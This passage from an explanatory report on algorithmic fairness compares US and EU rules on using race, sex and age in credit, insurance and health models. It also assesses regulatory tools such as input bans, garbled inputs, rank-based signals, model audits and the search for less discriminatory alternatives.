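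|---|---|---|---|
| Younger men | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Older men | 80 | 80 | 20 |
| Younger women | 80 | 80 | 20 |
| Older women | 30 | 30 | 70 |
| Total | 195 | 195 | 115 |

When the hospital uses sex and age, it makes 80 fewer mistakes in total but 40 more about older women. The model adds points for being older and for being a woman, so if either is enough for a prediction of illness, both together must be too. A model that could treat the combination separately would make 30 mistakes about older women, the same as without sex and age, and only 75 in all.

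Scarce data can do similar harm even when the model is flexible. Suppose in every group, 40 percent of patients with a certain record are ill, so "healthy" is the best prediction for all of them. If the model learns separately about a group with only five such patients in the training data, there is a 32 percent chance that at least three of them are ill. In that case, the model will predict "ill" for everyone in that group with this record and be wrong 60 percent of the time instead of 40. Pooling these patients with several hundred from other groups would almost eliminate that risk.

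A model fitted only to a group's own data can serve that group better even when the data are scarce. In the data on high health needs, the model for Black patients was fitted to about 4,500 people and the model for White patients to about 34,600. The model fitted to Black patients was still more accurate for them, with an error of 0.042 instead of 0.049. But this comparison leaves out a model fitted to everyone's records, which would be the natural alternative when a group has little data.

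A hospital can look for such harm by comparing each group's error on fresh data with and without the attribute, though the smallest groups are the most at risk and the hardest to check. In *Participatory Personalization in Classification*, Joren, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) propose telling patients how much an attribute is likely to improve their own predictions, then letting them decide whether to report it. The older women in the example could then decline to give their sex and age, and the hospital would make 30 mistakes about them instead of 70.

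## What the law forbids and permits in 2026

The law can restrict a developer at four stages: collecting data about people, training a model, making predictions about new people and checking the results for bias. American and European lending rules differ at nearly every stage.

| Stage | US: cards, car loans and most other consumer credit | US: home purchase and refinancing | EU: consumer credit |
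|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Lenders may not ask about race or sex, with a few exceptions | Lenders must ask | Lenders may record sex, but need a special legal ground to record ethnicity or health |
| Training | No express rule, but many lenders avoid the attribute | No express rule, but many lenders avoid the attribute | Ethnicity and health only for detecting and correcting bias |
| Prediction | No race or sex; age within limits | No race or sex; age within limits | No sex, ethnicity or health |
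| Checking for bias | Allowed, usually with estimated attributes | Allowed, with recorded attributes | Allowed, with safeguards for ethnicity and health |

### The American input ban in credit

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age. It also protects people who receive public assistance or have used their rights under consumer credit law. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements the Act through Regulation B, which bans particular inputs but lets lenders consider any other information as long as they don't use it to discriminate on a prohibited basis.

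Age is a partial exception. A statistically sound scoring system may use it, provided that being elderly never counts against an applicant.

Regulation B also generally bars lenders from asking applicants for their race or sex. Lenders must ask, however, when an applicant is buying or refinancing a main home, so that regulators can monitor the results. Any lender may also ask in order to "self-test" its compliance, if it tells applicants that answering is voluntary. Few lenders outside the mortgage market seem to have this data.

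On May 1, 2026, the CFPB cut back its separate data rules for business lending. Lenders no longer have to report prices or reasons for refusal, according to *12 CFR Part 1002*, the bureau's summary of the regulation. The reports will therefore not show whether women's firms paid more for loans than men's firms.

### The end of the effects test

For almost fifty years, Regulation B combined the input ban with a test of results, called the "effects test". Under that test, a neutral practice could be illegal if it disproportionately burdened a protected group, unless it served a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet as well by less disparate means. The bureau removed the test in a rule issued on April 22, 2026, and effective July 21. Regulation B now states that the Act has no effects test.

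Suppose a car lender can choose between two models that predict default equally well, neither of which uses sex. Both approve 60 percent of men, but the first approves 50 percent of women and the second approves 57 percent. Under the old rule, a woman refused by the first model could argue that the lender had an equally good alternative with a smaller gap in approval rates. Under the new rule, the lender may use either model, unless it chose the first to turn women away.

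Intentional discrimination by proxy is still illegal. The CFPB's final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), preserves liability for neutral criteria that act as proxies and are "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" because of a protected trait. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel takes the same view in its June 12 opinion, *Whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act Creates Disparate-Impact Liability* (2026). Under this view, a lender discriminates intentionally if it chooses a neutral characteristic because it believes the characteristic correlates with a protected one.

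This standard fits a loan officer who avoids certain postcodes to keep out Black applicants. It is much harder to apply to a model that develops proxies during training. If the training software combines forty inputs in a way that reveals race, only because that combination predicts default, nobody has chosen a proxy. The case is harder if a lender learns from an audit that an input works mainly as a proxy, but keeps using it because it is profitable. The lender then knows about the effect but may not intend it. Lawyers could therefore advise lenders that it is safer not to run such audits.

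Some lenders asked the CFPB to confirm that they may still estimate applicants' race to check their own compliance. The bureau declined, saying such guidance would be too detailed for a regulation. It didn't forbid the practice, but lenders now have less reason to pay for it.

Under this Act, federal regulation now relies on the input ban alone. The bureau has also tightened the ban. Lenders could previously run "special purpose credit programs" that reserved loans for groups with poor access to credit, and could use race or sex to decide who was eligible. The new rule bars for-profit lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex in this way. In the lending audit by Coots and colleagues, a model without race or sex as inputs still misjudged the risk of women and of Black borrowers, so an input ban can miss such errors.

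### The bureau's reasons and the case against them

The bureau argues mainly from the credit act's wording. In 2015 the Supreme Court held in *Inclusive Communities* that a discrimination law covers disparate impact if its wording refers to the effects of actions as well as motives, and if that reading fits the law's purpose. The main employment law forbids practices that "otherwise adversely affect" workers, and the Fair Housing Act forbids making a home "otherwise" unavailable. The credit act has no such phrase. It forbids lenders to "discriminate against" applicants "on the basis of" certain traits, which the bureau reads as a rule about the lender's reasons.

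The old regulation relied on legislative history. A 1976 Senate report said courts could look at the effects of a lender's practices, and cited *Griggs*, the 1971 employment case in which the Supreme Court first recognised disparate impact. The bureau gives this report little weight because it considers the text clear.

It adds two policy arguments. One is that fear of liability may lead lenders to consider race when designing their policies, which the Act is meant to prevent and which may also be unconstitutional. The other is that lenders may avoid new models, including AI models that could widen access to credit, because they can't predict how the models will affect each group.

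Opponents reply that *Griggs* used the words "on the basis of" and that Congress copied them three years later. They also point out that the Act requires courts to consider how far a violation was intentional when they set punitive damages, which would be odd if every violation were intentional. The bureau answers that violations can be intentional to different degrees.

The opponents' best argument comes from the Fair Housing Act. Its section on home loans has no wording about effects either, yet the Supreme Court held that it covers disparate impact. The bureau replies that this section contains an exemption for property appraisers that would be pointless if only intentional discrimination were illegal. The exemptions in the credit act, it says, all excuse intentional distinctions. The difference is real, but it is a narrow basis for such a large change.

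Lower courts have given little guidance. By the bureau's count, two federal appeals courts have found that the Act covers disparate impact, without analysing its text, and two more have assumed so without deciding. Justice Department lawyers advised informally in 2018 that the old reading was reasonable. The Office of Legal Counsel explains the change by noting that courts at the time deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. A 2024 Supreme Court decision requires judges to find the best reading themselves, so the bureau's new interpretation gets no automatic deference either.

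### The two lawsuits

Two fair housing and lending groups, the National Fair Housing Alliance and Rise Economy, sued the bureau over the rule on May 27, 2026, in the federal court in Washington. Two consultancies that advise lenders on discrimination, BLDS and SolasAI, joined them as plaintiffs (National Fair Housing Alliance, *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief*, 2026). According to a law firm's summary, Orrick's *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule* (2026), the plaintiffs argue that the rule is arbitrary, contrary to the Act and beyond the bureau's powers, and that the bureau skipped required procedures. They also argue that the rule is invalid because of how the bureau's acting director came to office.

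The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) opposes the rule and represents the plaintiffs in the second suit. Its *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* describes the procedural complaints in more detail. They concern the 32-day public comment period, the analysis of costs and benefits, and the lack of a small-business panel before the bureau proposed the rule. The bureau considers the comment period long enough because it received about 64,500 comments.

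The plaintiffs didn't ask the judge, Beryl Howell, to suspend the rule while the case continues, so it is in force. Both sides will ask for a decision without a trial. Consumer Finance Monitor, a legal blog, reports that their written arguments will continue into January 2027.

The second suit began on October 29, 2026, in the federal court in Massachusetts. The National Urban League and an association of community developers are challenging the end of the effects test, the limits on special credit programs and the narrowing of the ban on discouraging people from applying (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). A win in either case could restore the old regulation without settling what the Act means, because a judge could strike down the new rule on procedural grounds alone.

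### Where American law still tests results

Mortgages and other loans secured on a home remain subject to a test of results because the Fair Housing Act covers them. The federal housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its regulation on disparate impact, but it can't overturn the Supreme Court's reading of the Act. The Act doesn't protect people on the basis of age or marital status, though, so it gives an older borrower less help than a Black borrower in challenging a neutral practice.

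A bank may therefore face different federal rules for two models built from the same data. If it refuses mortgages to many more Black applicants than white ones because of its model, a plaintiff can demand a business justification and propose a less disparate alternative. Under federal regulation, a plaintiff can't bring the same claim over a credit card model without evidence of intent, but could still ask a court to reject the bureau's reading of the credit act.

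Federal agencies are unlikely to bring disparate-impact cases. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the credit act against many lenders outside banking. On August 7, 2026, according to Husch Blackwell's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and "Unfair Discrimination" Enforcement*, it announced that it will no longer bring such cases in any context but will continue to pursue intentional discrimination. The FTC approved the policy 2–0 and agreed to loosen some obligations in three past settlements, two of them with car dealership groups.

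The *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims* also objects to the usual way of checking for racial disparities, which is to estimate race from surnames and addresses. It lists this method among "dodgy statistical methodologies" and cites criticism of its high error rates for minorities. Coots and colleagues worry that such errors hide disparities, while the commission's concern is that lenders will be accused of disparities that don't exist. Recording applicants' race would address both concerns, but Regulation B mostly prevents lenders from doing so outside the mortgage market.

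Hiring law is different because Congress wrote disparate impact into the statute in 1991, so an agency can't remove it by changing a regulation. The Justice Department instead questioned whether disparate impact is constitutional in an opinion of June 9, 2026, arguing that the government may not coerce employers into decisions motivated by race.

State laws can fill part of the gap in federal credit law. Every state except Mississippi has some law against credit discrimination, though not all of these laws cover unintended effects. State courts don't have to follow the bureau's reading of the federal act when they interpret state law. NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong laws. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that a credit decision with a disparate impact may break state law. In May 2026, Maryland added protection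 against discriminatory effects to its housing law.

The Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike down New Jersey's disparate-impact rule (Romero 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). The association argues that the rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids.

How serious this conflict is depends on how a lender reduces a disparity. Setting a lower cut-off for one race would clearly use race in the decision. A lender can instead compare several race-blind models and pick an equally accurate one with a smaller gap, or choose a better outcome to predict, as Auerbach and colleagues did with hospital data. These methods treat two applicants with the same record alike, but someone must still compare the results by race before choosing the model. The bureau's constitutional argument is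 broad enough to cast doubt on that step too.

### Europe's permission to check for bias

European data protection law starts from a general ban on processing "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. The ban has exceptions, such as explicit consent, but developers were often unsure whether any of them covered a test for bias. Article 4a of the EU's AI Act, in force since July 27, 2026, provides a specific exception. A developer may process such data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, under these conditions:

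- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be good enough.
- Technical limits prevent reuse of the data, and the developer applies up-to-date security and privacy measures, such as replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people with a duty of confidentiality have access, and the developer documents that access.
- The developer does not pass the data to anyone else or let others see them.
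- The developer deletes the data after correcting the bias or at the end of the retention period, whichever comes first.
- The developer's records explain why the processing was necessary and why other data would not do.

The article replaces a provision that covered only providers of "high-risk" systems, which include models for judging people's creditworthiness. It extends the permission to other systems and to organisations that use AI systems built by someone else.

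Sex and age are not special categories, so a European lender can compare its model's errors for men and women without relying on Article 4a. It needs only an ordinary legal ground for using personal data.

Some of the safeguards make it harder to check for bias. If nobody else may see the data, an independent auditor can't take a copy to repeat the developer's test. If the developer deletes the data after correcting the model, it will need new data to check a year later whether the bias has returned. The article doesn't oblige anyone to supply the data, so a lender that has never recorded its customers' ethnicity may have no data to check with.

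The permission covers correction as well as detection, which suggests that a developer may use ethnicity during training, for example to give more weight to records from a group for which the model makes less accurate predictions. It does not cover using ethnicity to score new applicants.

### What European lenders may use to judge applicants

The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, which member states have had to apply since November 20, 2026, restricts the inputs to a credit decision more than American law does. Lenders must assess applicants using only necessary and proportionate information about their income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances. They may not use special categories of data or get information from social networks. Applicants can ask for a human to review an automated assessment.

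The European rule is closer to the approved list of inputs that Gillis simulated than to Regulation B. An American lender may test shopping habits or the brand of an applicant's phone as predictors, as long as it doesn't intend them as proxies. A European lender would first have to explain why these count as financial or economic circumstances.

The directive may also cover some proxies. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that data can belong to a special category if they reveal a sensitive fact indirectly, as a partner's name can reveal sexual orientation. It is unclear how far the ruling extends. If it extended to every input that helps to predict ethnicity, lenders could hardly use an address, and perhaps not even income.

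European directives on equal treatment by ethnic origin and by sex also forbid "indirect discrimination", meaning a neutral practice that puts one group at a particular disadvantage, unless the practice is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. This rule is close to the effects test that the American bureau removed.

### Sex and insurance prices after Test-Achats

Europe's best-known input ban concerns insurance. A 2004 directive prohibited sex-based differences in individual premiums but let member states make exceptions where accurate statistics showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. Women generally paid less for car insurance because they caused fewer costly accidents, and men generally got larger yearly payments from the same pension savings because they died younger.

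Test-Achats, a Belgian consumer organisation, challenged its country's exception for life insurance. The Court of Justice ruled in March 2011 that an exception without a time limit was incompatible with the directive's aim of equal treatment. From December 21, 2012, insurers had to offer men and women the same price for new contracts if they were alike on every other factor the insurer used.

The ruling restricts using customers' sex for prediction but not collecting it. In guidelines published later in 2011, the European Commission said that insurers could still record sex and use it to calculate their reserves and overall price levels. It said they could also use factors correlated with sex if these were risk factors in their own right, such as engine size in car insurance, even if men drive more powerful cars. Pricing methods that estimate the effect of sex and then average it out seem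 compatible with these guidelines, because two customers who differ only in sex get the same price.

Average premiums for men and women remained unequal after the ban. In Britain, the price comparison site Confused.com reported in early 2017 that men were paying about £100 a year more than women for car insurance, a wider gap than when the ban began. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the ban, because men and women also differ in what they drive, how far they drive and how often they claim. But it shows that average premiums can differ widely even when insurers treat otherwise identical men and women equally.

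Proxies may explain some of the gap. In *Indirect Gender Discrimination and the "Test-Achats Ruling"*, the economist Stephen McDonald (2015) compared British car insurance quotes from before and after the ban. For young drivers, whose risks differ most by sex, he found signs that insurers began charging relatively more in occupations dominated by men and relatively less in those dominated by women. A young man in a mostly female occupation could therefore gain from the ban, while a young woman in a mostly male one could pay more both because insurers could no longer use her sex and because of her job.

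### Barring the attribute from decisions or from view

American and European law both keep race and sex out of individual credit decisions. They differ most in whether a developer can find out how the resulting model affects each group. Outside the mortgage market, American rules keep these attributes largely out of lenders' records as well as their models. Federal credit regulation has also dropped the effects test, which gave lenders a reason to estimate the attributes anyway. European rules let a developer use the attributes, but only to check and correct the model.

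So far, this difference is mostly in what developers may do rather than what they have done. The AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems, including credit models, to examine their data for bias, but the EU has postponed those duties. Until they apply, a European lender can also choose not to check for bias, although the law on indirect discrimination gives it a reason to check.

The difference matters most after a lender finds a problem, such as a model that overestimates women's risk. A European lender can use its records of customers' sex to rebalance the training data and then test the new model on men and women separately. An American car lender probably has only guesses about which customers are women, and a firewall may keep even those from its modellers.

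## Plain bans, altered inputs and rules on the model compared

A regulator concerned about how a lender treats women or Black applicants can ban an input, have someone alter the inputs before the lender sees them, set rules for the finished model, or judge the lender by its results.

Gillis, Nelson and Spiess (2024), in *Regulating Algorithms*, sort such rules by the stage at which they apply. An input ban applies before training, so the regulator can write it without seeing any data. This takes little effort, but the ban can't depend on what the data show. A rule on the model applies after training but before the lender uses the model. A rule on results applies once the lender has scored real applicants, when any harm has already happened.

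The middle stage is an advantage of software, since nobody can inspect a loan officer's whole policy in advance. The regulator can also set a standard for one stage and check it at a later one. For example, it could write a rule for models but examine only the lenders whose results look bad.

### The case for a plain ban

A plain ban takes a regulator less work than any of the alternatives. The regulator can state it in one sentence and check it by reading a list of inputs, without data on who defaults or estimates of each group's errors.

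The check is only easy if the lender shows the regulator its model. Rambachan and colleagues note that in practice a regulator may see only a limited number of past decisions, not the rule behind them. It is hard to tell from decisions alone whether a lender used sex or a permitted input correlated with sex. A regulator who reads the list of inputs can confirm that the lender obeyed the ban, but not whether the ban did any good.

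A second argument is that the regulator doesn't need to know the developer's motives. Hiding the group can limit the harm a hostile developer does, as with the biased hospital in Example A. A ban makes most sense when the regulator knows neither which employers are prejudiced nor which facts about applicants predict good work, a situation Rambachan and colleagues describe for human decision-makers.

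But a regulator that doesn't know the developer's motives can't predict what its ban will do. In Example A, the ban can narrow the gap or widen it, depending on how the hospital weights the two groups.

The third argument is that many people object to being judged by their group, whatever the error rates. Results about error rates can't refute this, because the objection is to the procedure. In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (2026), Luo, Ghanta and colleagues asked 18 people without AI training to write their own fairness criteria for a credit-rating model with 20 features. The participants explained in their own words what fairness meant to them, then used a tool to turn their ideas into rules that a computer could check.

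The tool let participants limit differences in results between groups and restrict how the model used its features. For instance, they could mark sex as "Does Not Contribute" or require that credit history matter more than being a foreign worker. They wrote criteria for both results and features, and their ideas of fairness took shape as they looked at the model's features. So at least some people care about which facts a model uses as well as about its results.

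This is modest support for a ban. The sample was small, the researchers recruited it through a university, and they explained which features the law protects before anyone wrote a criterion. The tool also offered exclusion as a ready-made option. The participants also wanted the results to meet certain conditions, so a ban alone would not satisfy them all.

Anyone who objects to being judged by group should also object to the blind model in the divided city, which a ban would allow even though it used address as a proxy for group membership. Addressing that objection would require a rule against proxy effects, because deleting the group column from the data doesn't prevent them.

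### Who would alter the inputs

Altering inputs requires someone to handle the data before the developer receives it. Some institutions already do this. The College Board, which runs the SAT, turns a student's answers into a single score between 400 and 1600, and universities see the score. Berkeley administrators played the same role when they gave the law school's admissions committee test scores only in intervals, a case that Liang and colleagues cite.

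Suppose the intervals were five points wide. Applicants with scores of 165 and 169 would look the same, so the committee would have to choose between them by grades, essays or work experience. The administrators would change who got in without writing an admissions rule. They would not need to know anyone's race, because the intervals would be the same for everyone.

Coarsening of this kind is crude because its effect depends on what the committee uses instead. The intervals could make admissions less equal if the committee turns to the prestige of an applicant's college. Coarsening also can't add noise for only one group, which the best garbling requires when the regulator cares most about the gap between groups.

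To add noise of that kind, the intermediary must know every applicant's group and keep it secret from the developer. In lending, the intermediary could be the lender's own compliance team, a credit bureau or a public agency. The compliance team works for the company that would profit from the unaltered data. A bureau is more independent, but the lender also collects information from applicants without going through the bureau. A public agency would have to keep a register of the race of millions of borrowers, and many of them would probably dislike the register more than the problem it was meant to solve.

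Outside the mortgage market, an American intermediary would usually have to guess applicants' race from their names and addresses. Wrong guesses would lead it to add some of the noise to the wrong people's data. In Example B, reversing 40 percent of group r's test results gives errors of (0.40, 0.40). If the intermediary assigns one person in ten in each group to the wrong group, the errors become about (0.36, 0.41). The errors are then unequal again, and group b is slightly worse off than it would be without any noise.

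### Whether the alteration is itself disparate treatment

Liang and colleagues raise but do not resolve a legal puzzle. A developer that receives altered inputs never sees a person's group, so its model gives the same decision to any two people with the same altered inputs. The model may therefore be formally blind to group, even though the procedure as a whole is not.

In Example A, take two patients who both have the symptom, one from each group:

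| Rule | Chance of treatment, group r | Chance of treatment, group b |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on the attribute | 100% | 100% |
| Full disclosure | 0% | 100% |
| Random noise for group r | 21% | 100% |

With the noise in place, a court that examined only the hospital's model would find that it did not use the attribute, but a court that followed the two patients from their records to their treatment would find that the outcome depended on their group. The second approach seems more convincing, because under the first any company could get around a ban by having a separate office sort its data by race before the modellers received them.

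If a public agency adds the noise, the government is treating people differently by race, which American constitutional law strictly limits. In Europe, the AI Act lets a developer use ethnicity data to correct bias but not pass it to anyone else, so an outside intermediary would need some other legal basis. Adding noise for one group therefore looks legally risky in most fields where regulators would want it.

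Berkeley's intervals avoid much of this, because two applicants with the same score get the same interval. A challenger could still argue that the administrators chose the intervals because of race, and that argument might succeed under a legal standard based on intent.

### Signals that reveal nothing about the group

A regulator could go further and require that whatever the lender sees carry no information about an applicant's group. Strack and Yang (2024), in *Privacy-Preserving Signals*, work out exactly which signals meet this requirement. For every message t and every group g, the signal must satisfy

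P(G = g | T = t) = P(G = g).

If half of all applicants are women, half of the applicants with any given message must be women. A plain ban rarely achieves this, because the permitted inputs usually change the probability that an applicant is a woman.

The basic solution is to rank people within their own group. If ω is an applicant's predicted risk, the lender receives

q = F(ω | g),

the share of the applicant's group whose risk is no higher than theirs. A woman with q = 0.25 is at the end of the safest quarter of women. Ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1 in every group, so a rank reveals nothing about which group a person belongs to. When many people have the same risk, a random draw separates them.

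In this invented example, the two groups are equally large and each quarter of a group has its own default risk:

| Position in own group | Risk in group r | Risk in group b | Average risk at this position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safest quarter | 5% | 10% | 7.5% |
| Second quarter | 10% | 20% | 15% |
| Third quarter | 15% | 30% | 22.5% |
| Riskiest quarter | 20% | 40% | 30% |

Suppose the lender makes money on loans with a risk below 18 percent. If it knows everyone's exact risk, it approves three quarters of group r and one quarter of group b. If it knows only the ranks, it approves the safer half of each group.

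With equal approval rates, the lender now refuses people in group r with a risk of 15 percent, who would have been profitable, and lends to people in group b with a risk of 20 percent, who are not. If its gain on each loan is proportional to 18 percent minus the borrower's risk, its total gain falls by about 16 percent. The lender would still prefer the ranks to no information, because the average risk is 18.75 percent and without information it would lend to nobody.

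Strack and Yang prove that every signal that reveals nothing about the group is a garbling of such a ranking, possibly with the ranks shuffled within a group. The unshuffled ranking is the best of these signals for a lender that cares only about the average risk behind each message. In the example, the smallest possible loss under this requirement is therefore 16 percent.

The requirement is stricter than averaging the attribute out of a model, which leaves differences in average scores that come from people's other characteristics. Ranking removes every difference between the groups, including those that reflect real differences in risk, but it doesn't equalise errors or default rates. In the example, approved borrowers in group b default twice as often as those in group r.

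Whoever builds the ranking must know each applicant's group and the distribution of risk in each group. Hiding the attribute from the lender therefore requires collecting it first, which a collection ban prevents. The legal puzzle also arises again, because the lender refuses a group r applicant with a risk of 20 percent and approves a group b applicant with the same risk.

An earlier version of the paper, Strack and Yang (2023), *Privacy Preserving Signals*, turns the theorem into a procedure for regulators:

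1. The regulator decides which characteristics are legitimately relevant, such as credit history.
2. The firm predicts the outcome with any model and any inputs it likes.
3. The firm converts each prediction into a rank among people of the same group with the same relevant characteristics.
4. The firm may shuffle the ranks, as long as they stay evenly spread in each group.
5. The firm decides on the basis of the resulting ranks.

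For a lender that cares only about expected repayment, the regulator can drop the fourth step. The regulator doesn't need to know the firm's aims and can monitor compliance by comparing decisions for people from different groups who are alike on the relevant characteristics. In this form, the procedure is in effect a rule on the model's output, since the firm sees all the inputs.

The result depends heavily on which characteristics are counted as relevant in the first step. If credit history is one of them, the ranking compares people with similar credit histories, and any difference between the groups' credit histories still affects the decisions. The procedure equalises less as more characteristics are counted as relevant. *Privacy-Constrained Signals* (2025) relaxes the requirement differently, by extending the theory to signals that may reveal a limited amount about the protected attribute.

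Hiding the group can also benefit the wrong people. Strack and Yang analyse a seller who knows how much each customer would pay but must offer both groups the same range of prices. Suppose the two groups are equally large. Half of group r would pay 10 and half would pay 8, while in group b the amounts are 8 and 6. Without the rule, the seller would charge each person the most they would pay. With the rule, a seller who uses only each customer's rank within their group charges 8 to the upper half of each group and 6 to the lower half. Everyone in group r saves 2, and nobody in group b saves anything. The whole benefit goes to the group willing to pay more, which is probably not the group the law meant to help.

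### Disclosure in place of an input ban

Rambachan and colleagues propose one rule on the model, which would allow every predictive input in exchange for full disclosure. Suppose two employers have the same data on what makes a good worker. One hires everybody with a predicted score above 60. The other hires men above 60 and women above 70. A regulator that saw only the résumés and the hiring decisions might take years to establish the difference. With full disclosure, it can see the cut-offs and require the second employer to use the first employer's rule.

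This works only if everyone agrees on the outcome the model should predict, as Rambachan and colleagues acknowledge. For example, full disclosure of the hospital algorithm that ranked patients by cost would have shown that it predicted costs accurately, and a regulator that accepted cost as the target would have found nothing wrong.

Developers also resist disclosure. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) reviews the three reasons they usually give: people would game the system, competitors would learn trade secrets, and the model is too complex for anyone to understand. All three can be true, but a developer can also use them to hide choices that serve its own interests. The article suggests checking the model's "error profile", the distribution of its errors across groups, for signs that the developer's interests conflict with the public's. A regulator could perhaps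 ask every developer for an error profile and demand the full model only where the profile looks suspicious. Producing the profile would also require data on which groups people belong to.

### Prescribing how the model handles race

A regulator could also tell developers how to treat race when they build a model. In *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, Yang and Dobbie distinguish the direct effect of race, which arises when race is an input, from its proxy effects, which arise when other inputs are correlated with race. A plain ban removes only the direct effect. Yang and Dobbie propose two methods that remove both, and say these methods can work even when every input is correlated with race.

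The first method, proposed by Pope and Sydnor, trains the model with race and then averages race out of the predictions. The second trains the model on white people only and applies it to everybody, so that no input can gain weight by standing in for race. In the version of the divided city where living in the south adds four points of risk, the first method gives scores of 15 percent in the north and 19 percent in the south. The second, trained on group r alone, gives 10 and 14 percent. Both keep the four-point difference and rank people identically, but a court that detained everyone above a fixed score would detain fewer people under the second.

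Yang and Dobbie tested their two proposals on data from New York City's pretrial system, where judges decide whether to detain defendants until trial. They found that nearly all commonly used algorithms include inputs correlated with race, and that the resulting proxy effects disadvantage Black defendants. They report that both proposals substantially reduced the number of Black defendants detained, compared with the usual algorithms.

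A fall in detentions doesn't show that the predictions improved. A later study of New York bail decisions, *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2024), defines an algorithm as discriminatory if its inputs differ systematically between people who would behave in the same way. For example, of two defendants who would both return to court, the one from a heavily policed neighbourhood may have more arrests on record. Removing such differences eliminated discrimination in this sense and also made the predictions more accurate. That is plausible, because the extra arrests in the example result from policing and don't indicate whether the defendant will return.

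Courts observe misconduct only among the defendants they release, so Arnold and colleagues dealt with the missing outcomes by using the nearly random assignment of cases to judges. A regulator without such a natural experiment would find it harder to prescribe the same correction.

Both of Yang and Dobbie's methods use race in training but not in scoring, so a ban on using race in training would block them. Yang and Dobbie argue that the methods uphold equal protection, since the finished model doesn't treat people differently because of race.

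### Auditing a model that is too complex to read

A regulator may learn little even from a complete copy of a modern credit model. *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) studies a regulator overseeing a lender whose aims differ from its own. The regulator can see only a simplified description of the lender's complex model. In the paper's theory, that description is a linear summary of how the score depends on a few key variables.

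The regulator has three choices. It can allow only models simple enough to understand completely. It can allow complex models and inspect what Blattner and colleagues call an "agnostic" summary, made up of the variables that best summarise the score overall. Or it can allow complex models and inspect what they call a "targeted" summary, made up of the variables most closely related to the problem it cares about, such as differences between racial groups.

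They tested all three on credit bureau data. The lender's model was a large set of decision trees that used more than 500 features and was trained on data from more than 200,000 borrowers.

| Rule for the lender | Difference in approval rates between non-minority and minority applicants | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 4.5 points | Best |
| Simple model only | About 3.5 points | Considerably worse |
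| Complex model, agnostic audit | 0.9 points | Good |
| Complex model, targeted audit | Close to zero | Good |

Requiring a simple model was the worst of the three options for both the regulator and the lender, since it lost a lot of accuracy and barely reduced the gap. This weakens the case for the common demand that lenders use only models anyone can understand. In the theory, full transparency is best only if the regulator's ideal model is easier to describe in simple terms than the difference between what the regulator and the lender want. That could happen if their aims differ greatly or if simple models predict nearly as well as complex ones.

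The targeted audit did best because it examined the part of the model where the lender had the most reason to depart from the regulator's wishes. The regulator therefore needs to know how the lender's interests conflict with its own. An audit designed to find racial differences may miss a lender that takes too much risk in a recession, a problem that Blattner and colleagues study separately and that requires auditing different variables. Any summary of the model also leaves something out, so a lender that knows which variables the auditor will inspect can comply on those and do as it likes with the rest.

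The experiment measures fairness by approval rates. A regulator that wanted equal errors or accurate scores for each group would have to target different features. It might also reject the near-zero gap if the lender achieved it by misjudging people's risk.

### Searching for a less discriminatory model

The last instrument lets the developer choose the inputs and methods, but tests the model's outputs. One such test, in American disparate-impact law, is whether another model (a "less discriminatory alternative") would serve the business as well with a smaller disparity.

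Alternatives probably exist, partly because many models can be equally accurate and still make different mistakes. If two models each misjudge 120 of the same 1,000 applicants but share only 60 of those mistakes, they disagree about 120 applicants, and one may approve many more women than the other. A lender that trained only one model has probably not picked the one with the smallest gap between men and women.

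*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) examines the limits of this search. The most awkward limit is that strong results on existing data can't prove that an alternative is good. The paper shows that if no two applicants are identical, some rule is perfectly accurate on the lender's old data and has no disparity among its recent applicants. The rule approves only the people in the old data who repaid and everyone in the recent data. No court would accept it, but a flexible model can do something similar less obviously by memorising its data.

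Developers normally test a model on fresh data to guard against it memorising its training data, but by the time of a lawsuit both sides have usually seen all the data. The recent applicants' outcomes are also incomplete, because repayment takes years and the people the lender refused had no loan to repay. Laufer and colleagues conclude that a court must judge how well the alternative would work in future, and that this requires a standard of reasonableness as well as numbers. They would be more suspicious of an alternative that is much more complex than the original model.

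A second limit is arithmetic. If 90 percent of group r and 80 percent of group b would repay, a perfectly accurate lender's approval rate is 10 percentage points higher for group r. With groups of equal size, closing that gap requires mistakes about at least 5 percent of all applicants. A lender whose model is wrong about 12 percent of applicants can't blame its gap on this limit, because a model with no gap could still make fewer mistakes, though the lender's inputs may not allow such a model. Laufer and colleagues find that in most reasonable settings some model with a smaller disparity is mathematically possible.

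The third limit is computational. Finding a model with a smaller disparity at a given level of performance is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. Laufer and colleagues think this will rarely matter in practice. In their tests, randomly generating alternative models of the same type sometimes reduced the disparity on fresh data without reducing performance. So a lender can't use the difficulty of finding the best model as a reason not to look for a better one.

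Rules on results also penalize developers for changes they didn't cause. Suppose a lender approves everyone with a clean credit record, and 60 percent of men and 60 percent of women have one. Then a large employer of women closes, and the share among women falls to 50 percent. The lender's approval rates for men and women now differ by 10 points, although its model hasn't changed. Gillis and colleagues note that results generally depend on who applies and on the economy as well as on the model. They would rather judge whether the model was reasonable given what the developer knew, as long as the regulator has the resources to check.

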